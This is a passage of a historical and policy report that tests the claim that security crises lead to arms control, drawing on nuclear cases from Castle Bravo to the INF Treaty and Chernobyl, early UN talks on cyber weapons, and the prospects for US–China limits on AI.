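# Do security crises lead to arms control? The record in cyber conflict and the case of AI

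## The claim that crises produce arms control, and how to test it

Arms control, in its accepted meaning, covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) takes this definition from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who set it out in 1961. The definition includes a telephone line between two capitals as well as a treaty that abolishes a class of missile. Such agreements are rare. Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, less than one a year worldwide.

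A popular explanation for the timing of arms control agreements is that governments restrain a weapon after it has frightened them. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kennedy (2026) wrote in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, for Channel 4 News, that by September 2026 many people were drawing the parallel with AI, though she expected no truce.

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article of May 2026, makes a strong version of the claim. It argues that many turning points in the governance of new technology came from events that shocked governments into action, and that years of abstract debate had done much less. It credits the Cuban missile crisis and the big nuclear tests of the 1950s with leading to the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Chernobyl reactor accident with leading to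 rules on reporting nuclear accidents. The article suggests that Claude Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed governments that spring, might be starting to have a similar effect on talks between the United States and China.

In this report, a shock is a sudden event that makes governments see a security danger as greater or nearer. A trigger is a shock without which an agreement would have come much later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The strong claim is that shocks are triggers. Showing that an agreement followed a shock doesn't establish this, because the claim is about what would have happened without the shock.

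### How a shock can help

A shock can influence leaders directly by giving them a concrete event to consider, rather than only a probability of disaster that experts dispute. Near misses and demonstrations can also inform leaders, even if nobody dies. A demonstration may greatly change a president's views even when it tells specialists nothing new.

A crisis can also weaken domestic opponents of a deal, who have a serious argument. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are spending so heavily on it. A government that accepts limits gives up some of that power. This argument is probably harder to make in the month after an AI weapon has shut down the country's own hospitals.

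A crisis can also help pass proposals that already exist. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described American policy-making as three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, solutions that specialists have worked out (often for some other problem), and the politics of the day. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and whoever has a finished proposal can push it through. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the "focusing events" that open such windows. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued over oil-spill bills for more than a decade, and it passed one the year after the spill.

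Kingdon and Birkland wrote about domestic politics, where a policy change needs only one window. An arms agreement needs a window in each capital at the same time. An oil spill off Alaska can open a window in Washington but not in Moscow. So it matters a good deal whether a shock is shared, meaning that rival governments both suffer or both fear the same harm.

### How it can hurt

The same event can also push governments apart. If the victim blames a rival, a leader who negotiates with that rival a month later looks weak. The victim may retaliate, and it may also buy more of the weapon because the attack has shown how well it works. It also has reasons to keep secret what the attackers reached, how it traced them and what it is building in response. Most agreements require both sides to disclose more, which a frightened state is reluctant to do.

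Alarm without an attack can have a similar effect. In September 2026, while the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hurried rules would make the United States lose the race to China, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there had to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said that Washington thinks AI is risky but worries more about technological competition with China, and that Beijing regards the calls to slow down as an American attempt to assert dominance.

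*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result from a model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Each racer compares what it gets by leading with what it gets by following. A disaster harms both equally whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out of the comparison. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes the danger look worse, therefore changes little so long as the loser of the race gets almost nothing. If each racer also believes that its own odds of avoiding disaster are better than its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race, because each has more reason to stop the other from winning.

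The cost of disaster cancels only when a side compares leading with following. It still matters when the alternative is an agreement under which neither side builds the system. The paper allows that a shock severe enough to bring in outside liability for damage, or a binding promise to share the winnings, could alter the race, but in its model fear of disaster alone cannot.

### What governments can agree on

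The term "arms control" covers so much that any crisis can seem to have produced some. *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* (Péczeli 2024) describes the range of tools, which can be ranked roughly by how binding they are.

Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notices of incidents, are the lowest rung. They lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapon. Norms, which are shared, non-binding rules for how states should behave, rank above them, followed by political commitments, which are public but not legally binding promises between governments. One of Péczeli's examples of a political commitment is a promise by nuclear powers not to launch cyber operations against each other's nuclear command systems. She concedes that compliance would be hard to check and that the promise would have to rest on the threat of a reply in kind. Treaties rank higher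 because they are legally binding, and the top rung is a treaty with verification, meaning some way to check that the other side complies.

A treaty can be legally binding without being verified. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding, but decades of negotiation have not given it a formal verification system, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They attribute this to the mix of governments and private firms involved, the worldwide spread of expertise, and the peaceful uses of most biological research. Péczeli's toolkit also includes export controls, but they don't belong on this ladder because a state typically imposes them on a rival without the rival's agreement.

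The rungs differ in speed as well as strength. Péczeli notes that informal measures take less time to negotiate, need no ratification and adapt more easily when the technology changes, but that states can also reverse or ignore them more easily. If policy windows are as short as Kingdon thought, states may have time to agree on a hotline or a joint statement before one closes, but not on a verified treaty.

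### Attribution, verification and the patch

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack, well enough to act on it. Radar can trace a ballistic missile back towards its launch site, but a network intrusion may come through hijacked machines in several other countries. Investigators have to work from indirect signs, such as code that resembles earlier tools, servers the attackers have used before, the hours they work and perhaps spies' reports. Attackers can fake some of these. Governments are often most reluctant to publish their best evidence, because it would show the attacker how to hide next time. Even when investigators have firmly identified the hackers, they may not know whether the hackers' government ordered the attack, tolerated it or was unaware of it.

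Verification is easier when there is an object to measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a forbidden Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They see no comparable test for AI systems. There is no obvious test for cyber weapons either. These consist of files and know-how, which anyone who has them can copy at no cost.

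A cyber weapon usually exploits a mistake in software. A zero-day flaw is a weakness that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet repaired (the maker has had zero days to fix it). A patch is a correction that the maker sends to users. Patching is slow because every user has to install the new version, and a hospital or power company may wait months because it cannot switch the machine off. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old version with the new one, work out what the flaw was, and attack anyone who hasn't updated.

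A government faces a dilemma when its own agency finds a zero-day flaw. If it tells the software's maker, everyone gets the patch, including its rival. If it keeps quiet, it has a weapon, but its own hospitals remain vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw. The victim of a cyberattack can also patch its systems without its rival's cooperation, whereas a state has no comparable defense against a nuclear warhead. That is some reason to expect cyber shocks to lead rivals to negotiate less often than nuclear ones do.

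### What an inspector sees

Even if a shock makes both governments want a deal, they may still fail to reach one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what inspectors learn besides whether the other side is cheating. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its good faith by giving inspectors full access. A deal has to be transparent enough for the watching side to detect cheating, and secure enough that what it learns doesn't tempt it to attack or to build up its own arms. If the access needed to detect cheating would also create that temptation, no deal is possible.

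Their model makes this exact. State B has promised not to arm. If it cheats, its effort succeeds in any one period with probability λ, and then everyone knows; if it does not succeed, the other side still detects it with probability τ. So cheating comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Where B admits no inspectors, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

Here S is the surplus from avoiding an arms race or war, k is the cost of arming, W is the value of conflict to B once it has the new weapon, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the reward B puts at risk by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspection raises τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection had no side effects, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however great the temptation, so in their model it is the side effects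 that prevent deals.

Iraq is their starkest case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors. A thorough search meant entering the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and questioning staff of the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. At the time, the United States was backing plots to overthrow him. Senior US officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

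Coe and Vaynman's account of the years between the world wars bears more directly on the claim about crises. After the shared shock of the First World War, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. The shock may well have made them want limits, but it cannot explain this difference, because it preceded both outcomes and the governments were largely the same. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each side could monitor the other. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where ordinary espionage would find it. Aircraft factories could switch from civil to military work, so limits on aircraft needed inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its military stocks were. Péczeli adds that tight budgets had already restrained shipbuilding in the United States, Britain and Japan before the diplomats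 met.

Cyber weapons are among the harder weapons to limit. Coe and Vaynman note that warships should be easier, because they are large and easy to tell from civilian ships. If an inspector sees another country's stock of zero-day flaws, the inspector's own country can patch every one of them or use them. The Geopolitechs article reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations of AI models would become a channel for intelligence collection. They would probably find any inspection of a model's inner workings unacceptable, while promises that rest on outside testing may be too hard to verify.

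The trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. In the INF talks, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later developed a sensor for a single missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of other missiles. This took years of technical work, which a crisis cannot replace.

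### A worked illustration

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how these forces combine. Suppose that a state signs an agreement if

p × L > R + M,

where p is the probability of a disaster that the agreement would prevent, L the loss if it happens, R the advantage the state gives up by accepting limits, and M its exposure from inspection. Let L = 100, R = 4 and M = 3. If leaders put p at 2%, the harm avoided is worth 2 and the price is 7, so they refuse. A shock raises their estimate to 10%. The harm avoided is now worth 10, and they sign.

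But the shock may also have shown how useful the weapon is. If that raises R from 4 to 8, the threshold for agreeing rises to 11, and they refuse again even though they are five times as worried as before.

The calculation favors agreements in one respect, because it assumes that signing removes the whole danger. Wagman (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. If leaders expect enough cheating to halve the benefit, then even with R back at 4 the agreement brings a benefit of 5 and a loss of 7. Suppose instead that a hotline averts only a tenth of the harm, gives up no advantage, and brings a loss of 0.5 through exposure. At p = 2% its benefit is 0.2, which is too small to justify it. At 10% its benefit is 1, which is enough, and a rise in the value of the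 weapon makes no difference. If the real quantities look anything like these, shocks should produce hotlines much more readily than treaties.

### Judging the cases

Anyone who starts from the agreements and looks back for a crisis will nearly always find one, but can easily pick one that played no part. The Geopolitechs list credits the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the misuse of Facebook data, with giving political momentum to the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. The EU adopted that law in April 2016, nearly two years before the scandal broke in March 2018. The list also includes only shocks that were supposedly followed by a new rule. A fair test has to include crises that produced no agreement and agreements that came without a crisis.

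The test also has to allow for other causes. Vaynman attributes the timing of arms control agreements to political upheaval inside the rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest. Upheaval makes the other government less sure that its rival would cheat, and so more willing to risk a closely monitored deal. If an agreement follows both a crisis and a change of leader, the change of leader may have mattered more.

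Five questions can be put to each case.

1. Was the harm shared? If only one side suffered or felt afraid, only one side had a new reason to sign.
2. Did the victims know the culprit, and would the culprit have been a party to the agreement? A rival government can promise to stop, though blame makes it harder to sit down with. With a criminal gang or an accident there may be less blame between governments, and also less for either to give up.
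3. Was a proposal ready, and did leaders already favour it? If they did, the crisis may have fixed the date of an agreement that was coming anyway.
4. What did the governments agree? A hotline is weak evidence for a claim about treaties.
5. Did behaviour change because of the agreement? Attacks can fall off because the victims patched their systems, or because the attackers found better targets.

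## Nuclear crises and accidents, and the agreements that followed, 1954–1987

The main evidence for the claim that crises produce arms control is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which was followed the next summer by the hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow and the Limited Test Ban Treaty. By the time of the crisis, governments had been arguing about nuclear tests for eight years, in a dispute that began with an accident.

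### Fallout and the first test-ban talks

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons (equal to 6 million tons of TNT), but it reached 15. Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in American history and lists fear of fallout among the reasons for the eventual treaty. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing.

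Fallout was a shared danger, since dust from either side's tests settled on both sides' pastures and got into the milk, but a treaty still took nine years. In May 1955 the UN Disarmament Commission brought together the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada to negotiate an end to testing, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Testing continued, and the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, counts 231 tests by the three nuclear powers between 1953 and 1958.

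Governments first stopped nuclear testing without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would halt its tests if nobody else tested. A conference of scientists in Geneva that summer concluded that a network of monitoring posts could detect most explosions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, President Eisenhower then offered to negotiate a ban and to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain went nearly three years without a full-scale test. This was real restraint, though it was temporary and had no inspectors. It followed public protest and a scientific report, not a recent close call with nuclear war.

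The formal talks soon stalled over inspections. Aircraft could collect debris from an explosion in the air thousands of miles away, but an underground explosion sent out only seismic waves, and seismologists of the time could not reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the site whenever its instruments recorded something suspicious. In an oral history published by ADST (2016), an American participant recalled that the United States would not accept any plan without that right. The Soviet Union wanted to agree on the treaty before settling verification. It also feared that inspectors would spy. According to the JFK Library, they might have discovered that the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verification and secrecy.

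In the spring of 1960 the United States and the Soviet Union seemed close to a deal. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the talks collapsed and did not recover before Eisenhower left office. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

Leaving underground tests out of a ban would avoid the inspection problem. Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered one again in September 1961. That same month Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which gave officials time and staff to work on the details. On 27 August 1962, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties in Geneva, a ban on all tests that required inspections and a ban on tests in the air, in space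 and under water that did not. Buchleiter, in *Crises as Catalysts*, credits ACDA with helping to draft a limited ban that needed no on-site inspection, and cites its director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. The Soviet delegation rejected both drafts, and seven weeks after they were proposed an American U-2 photographed missile sites in Cuba.

### Cuba and the ten months after it

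Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October and ordered a naval blockade of Cuba. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw them, and Kennedy secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. During the crisis Kennedy told his brother that he put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even (Allison, 2022, *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*). Messages between the two leaders could take 11 hours. On the last day Khrushchev had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio because it was quicker than the diplomatic cable.

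Khrushchev moved first on testing, writing to Kennedy on 19 December 1962. Nine days later the Soviet ambassador confirmed to Averell Harriman, a senior State Department official, that Khrushchev accepted on-site inspections in principle. The meeting appears in the Office of the Historian's *December 1962*, a list of State Department papers. Kennedy replied warmly in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), writing that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons fully understood what using them would do. This exchange is probably the best evidence on the Soviet side that the crisis changed something. But Khrushchev was returning to an old position, since he had offered three inspections a year in 1960 and later withdrawn the offer.

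The two governments argued over the number of inspections. Khrushchev refused to accept more than three a year. The Americans asked for eight to ten and later lowered their request to seven. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many they needed. By spring 1963 the talks had stalled.

Sarah Bidgood, a historian of nuclear diplomacy, attributes some of this delay to the crisis itself in *A New Nuclear Arms Race Is a Real Possibility* (*Foreign Policy*, 2022). Khrushchev had put missiles into Cuba while his officials denied it, and Kennedy told him in November 1962 that the discovery had been a deep and dangerous shock to the American government and people. Bidgood argues that the resulting mistrust made progress on arms control almost impossible for eight months.

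Kennedy broke the deadlock in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as other states did not test there, and that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. On 20 June American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed the hotline agreement. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Harriman reached Moscow in mid-July and had an agreed text within two weeks. The three foreign ministers signed it there on 5 August.

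The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions if no radioactive debris leaves the testing state's territory (Atomic Archive, *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*). It grants no inspection rights, since each side could detect the banned explosions from outside the other's borders. By agreeing to these terms, Khrushchev accepted in substance the draft that his delegation had rejected before the crisis.

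### What the crisis added

The hotline was more clearly triggered by a crisis. American and Soviet officials had discussed a direct link before the Cuban missile crisis, but Bidgood notes that the idea had made little progress. The crisis showed both leaders that slow communication could be deadly, and within eight months they had an agreement. Without the crisis, it might have taken years. The agreement cost almost nothing and limited no weapons. The link carried typed text between teleprinters, although Allison describes it as a telephone. Using text meant that neither leader had to react to a voice or rely on an interpreter working at speed.

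The test ban is a harder case because both the text and Kennedy's wish for a ban predated the crisis. The JFK Library dates his support to 1956, when he was a senator. George Bunn, ACDA's general counsel at the time, later wrote that the crisis awakened interest on both sides in reaching an accommodation. Bidgood reports that Bunn also thought it gave Kennedy the authority to get any test ban through the Senate. An opinion column in The Daily Item (2013), a Massachusetts newspaper, calls the treaty a direct result of Kennedy's higher standing after Cuba. The column also credits a political deal, saying that Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, came round and spoke for the treaty after Kennedy agreed to drop an investigation of Eisenhower's former chief of staff. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported it on condition that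 the United States keep up a vigorous programme of underground tests.

Other pressures also favoured the treaty. *Selling the nuclear state*, a University of Nottingham thesis, explains it mainly through domestic politics, since it calmed public fears about fallout while weapons development went on. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats it as part of a wider settlement over Germany, because a ban would help to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. In July 1963, while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, Soviet and Chinese communists were also holding talks there, which ended in an open break. The break gave Khrushchev less reason to worry about Beijing's reaction to a deal with Washington.

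With all this in place, a partial ban would quite possibly have come within a few years anyway. The Cuban missile crisis seems to have brought it forward and made Senate approval more certain. That is a substantial effect, but it does not show that there would have been no treaty without the crisis.

After the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the air, which dealt with the fallout from their own tests, but France and China did not sign and continued for years. Underground testing increased, according to EBSCO's reference entry. The American stockpile also grew by almost 16 per cent between 1962 and 1968, and the number of Soviet warheads nearly tripled, according to Bidgood. William Perry, who later became US defense secretary, blamed part of this growth on the belief that Kennedy had beaten Khrushchev in Cuba. The Cuban crisis may therefore have hastened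 both the test ban treaty and the arms race.

### Collisions at sea

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed a series of incidents rather than a single dramatic crisis. During the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range, cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, while aircraft flew low over ships' decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with two Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on successive days. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after a low pass near an American aircraft carrier, killing its crew.

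The United States proposed talks in April 1968. The Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, the month in which a Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean. Naval officers did much of the negotiating, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there. It requires ships watching a foreign formation to stay out of its way and forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships. Each navy must also give warning of exercises that could endanger shipping. The two navies meet every year to review complaints, so that naval officers can discuss them before they reach foreign ministers.

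This agreement sets rules for behaviour and a procedure for complaints, but it does not limit the size or weapons of either navy. Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), judged that it had made serious incidents less frequent. It did not end them. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over rights of passage.

The collisions very probably caused the agreement, since there would have been little to agree on without them. Both navies were losing equipment and risking lives, and each could see who had hit whom. Captains could stop steering at each other's ships without giving up anything of military value. But five years passed between the *Walker* collisions and the signing, and the agreement also suited the larger warming of relations that produced the summit.

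### Able Archer and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles. By November the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe. That month NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff rehearsed the steps for releasing nuclear weapons. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

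Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Simon Miles, whose work Buchleiter cites, used declassified documents to show that Warsaw Pact leaders did not seriously think the exercise was a cover for a first strike. Other scholars accept that no Soviet attack was imminent but think it too early to rule out any risk of escalation. For arms control, what President Reagan came to believe matters more than what Soviet generals thought. He wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of the United States, and in January 1984 he gave a markedly softer speech about relations with Moscow. In *What Luck Has to Do With It*, Kalanyos studies the exercise and the false alarm together and concludes that a lucky escape can make decision-makers more careful.

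More careful leaders did not produce an agreement at first. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles on 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, because the new American missiles were arriving in West Germany. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty four years later, in December 1987. Reagan had proposed its central idea, that both sides should give up these missiles entirely, in 1981. Between the walkout and the treaty, the Soviet Union changed leaders twice. Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons. This sequence fits Vaynman's argument about upheaval inside a rival state better than the argument that fear leads to agreements.

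The treaty also faced opposition at home. According to Allison, William Buckley devoted an issue of his magazine, *National Review*, to condemning it as a "suicide pact". Reagan's anti-communist record protected him from such critics. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from each country watching the other. Of the cases so far, this agreement changed armaments most and was the most closely verified, but it has the weakest connection to a crisis. At most, Able Archer made Reagan more willing to deal with Gorbachev when the chance came.

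### Chernobyl

Chernobyl, which the Geopolitechs newsletter also lists, is a much better example. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow told other governments nothing for more than two days. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, over a thousand kilometres away, found radioactive contamination that had not come from their own reactors. Soviet television announced the accident that evening.

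Leaders of the main Western economies called for an international agreement in early May, and Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system on 14 May. Government experts met at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and finished a text by mid-August. The agency's member states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion, along with a second convention on emergency help.

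A state that joins the notification convention must immediately report any accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety abroad. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and any other information other states need to protect their people. The convention is legally binding, but in substance it resembles a confidence-building measure. It isn't strictly arms control, since it applies mainly to civilian plants. Even after Chernobyl, governments were not prepared to require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, so the convention leaves those reports voluntary.

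The effect of the Chernobyl accident is unusually easy to judge because governments had already had a chance to write a binding rule, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. They settled for voluntary guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1985. Within months of Chernobyl, they turned much the same material into a treaty. Agreement was easier because the fallout had crossed between East and West, no state had attacked another, and signing did not require anyone to give up a weapon. The Soviet government also needed to repair its reputation.

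Compliance has been weaker. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was the source, and no state reported an accident under the convention.

### Crises that brought no agreement

In August 1961 East Germany closed the border in Berlin and began to build the Wall. On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the city, and stayed until the next day. Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged through a private channel for both sides to pull back. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Kennedy had already asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending. American and Soviet diplomats issued a joint statement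 of principles on disarmament in September, but it set no limits. The four powers that occupied Berlin did not reach an agreement on the city until 1971.

The Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969 brought even less. In March Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River (Zhenbao in Chinese, Damansky in Russian), and dozens of soldiers died. Both states had nuclear weapons. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to reach Chinese leaders on a telephone line left over from the countries' alliance, but a Chinese operator refused to connect him. That summer Soviet officials hinted to foreigners that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. In September Kosygin met the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport. The meeting eased the immediate danger and restarted border talks, but the two governments signed no treaty on their eastern border until 1991, and the Soviet Union stationed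 far more troops along it in the meantime. Out of fear, China's leaders turned to the United States, and Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972.

Some crises have stopped arms control that was under way, as the U-2 affair did in 1960. In August 1968 Washington and Moscow were about to announce a summit that would open talks on limiting long-range missiles when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. President Johnson called off the announcement, and the talks opened fifteen months later under Nixon. In 1972 they produced a treaty limiting missile defenses and a temporary freeze on long-range missile launchers. The two countries had had no recent nuclear confrontation that would explain the timing.

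### Lessons from the brink, or beliefs already held

Many experts nonetheless trace the whole run of agreements to the Cuban missile crisis. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) quotes the best-known history of the crisis, by Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow, in which both nations come close to nuclear war and then move towards détente. In NTI's *Ask the Experts*, the former intelligence officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen says that the near miss shook both sides into acting quickly, and he lists steps from the hotline through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 to the Moscow summit of 1972. The order of events alone does not show that the crisis led to all of these. In 1961 the UN General Assembly had already endorsed an Irish proposal for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and China's first nuclear test in 1964 gave both superpowers a more recent reason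 to want one.

Allison's own argument is about what leaders learned from the Cuban missile crisis, and he draws six lessons. States that can destroy each other have to coexist, because a nuclear war would destroy the winner too. Their leaders need private ways to talk. They must avoid confrontations that leave a rival to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. Each has to accept limits on itself in exchange for limits on the other, and both have to stop more countries from getting the bomb. This is a persuasive account of what arms control requires, and Kennedy's speech of June 1963 shows that he saw the crisis in something like these terms. But Allison doesn't test whether Kennedy would have thought otherwise without the crisis. That seems unlikely, at least on the spread of nuclear weapons, because Kennedy had supported a test ban in the 1950s partly to prevent it.

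Bidgood began that test in a doctoral dissertation at King's College London and continued it at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), whose profile of her describes plans for a book and a series of articles. As Bidgood (2024) explains in *Do Nuclear Crises Lead to Arms Control?*, her method draws on psychologists' work on "wakeup calls". If coming close to nuclear war teaches leaders the value of restraint, their beliefs and policies should change afterwards. She examines the policies leaders pursued after such crises during the Cold War, and uses archives to establish what they believed before they took office and how far those beliefs changed.

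In the IGCC interview *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, Bidgood (2025) says that only some nuclear crises led to arms control, and that those that did so led to it mostly because of a belief the leader already held. Kennedy had strongly supported arms control long before the Cuban missile crisis, which gave him an opening to act. The interview discusses only Kennedy's case in detail, so its general finding is harder to assess than its finding about Cuba.

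Reagan's reading of the same crisis supports Bidgood's argument. In 1983 he said that the Soviet Union had backed down over Cuba because the United States had about eight times as many nuclear weapons. Bidgood argues that the crisis taught him the value of a strong deterrent, and he used that lesson to justify the military build-up of his first term. Kennedy and Reagan drew very different lessons from the same events, which suggests that crises do not teach leaders a fixed lesson. Bidgood concludes that a future nuclear crisis under a president who trusts mainly in deterrence could lead to more weapons.

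Beliefs alone can't explain the timing. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both in office during the Berlin crisis of 1961, and Kennedy already wanted a test ban, but they did not agree on a treaty until 1963. The Cuban missile crisis came between those dates, but so did ACDA's work on a ban without inspectors and the worsening quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. In *Why Leaders Pursue Arms Control*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Bidgood asks whether an existing belief in restraint is enough to produce a treaty. In her theory, a leader's convictions and outside events work together. On that view, the Cuban crisis mattered because Kennedy already wanted a test ban when it happened.

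## The first state cyberattacks and the first rules, 1998–2014

Limits on cyber conflict, like limits on nuclear testing, were proposed before the first big shock. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, passed on a warning from Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, about "information weapons", meaning tools for damaging another country's information systems (Lavrov 1998, *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*). Ivanov admitted that the threat was perhaps only potential so far, but he thought its effects could rival those of weapons of mass destruction. His draft resolution asked governments whether to develop legal rules banning the most dangerous information weapons and whether to set up an international centre to watch for threats.

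### Why Washington distrusted the proposal

Russia soon dropped all mention of weapons. In its revised draft of 2 November, the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1998), it asked only about "international principles" for protecting networks and fighting crime and terrorism. The General Assembly adopted a similar text in December without a vote. Ten governments then sent in their views, and only Belarus and Cuba joined Russia in supporting negotiations on limits, according to Johnson's *Is It Time for a Treaty on Information Warfare*, a chapter in a US Naval War College volume. The United States replied that general principles would be premature and that governments should deal with computer crime first.

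One American objection was to the term "information security". UNIDIR's *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2023) explains that Russia and several other states use it to mean protecting information itself as well as the networks that carry it. Under a treaty written in those terms, a government might treat foreign news or a dissident's website as an attack. *Removing the Heat from Cyber Competition and Conflict* (Healey and Maurer, 2016) quotes the political scientist Ronald Deibert, who thought that Moscow worried more about protest movements organising online than about protecting the internet. He also saw the proposal as an attempt to hold back the United States, which was well ahead in the technology.

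American officials also doubted that anyone could verify or enforce a ban. Michele Markoff, who handled the subject at the State Department, told Healey and Maurer that the United States wanted to rely on good defenses, while Russia wanted to constrain offense. Russia's conduct also hurt its case. Early in 1999, US investigators found several thousand intrusions into military computers that seemed to come from Russian territory, and Johnson writes that Moscow stonewalled every request for help.

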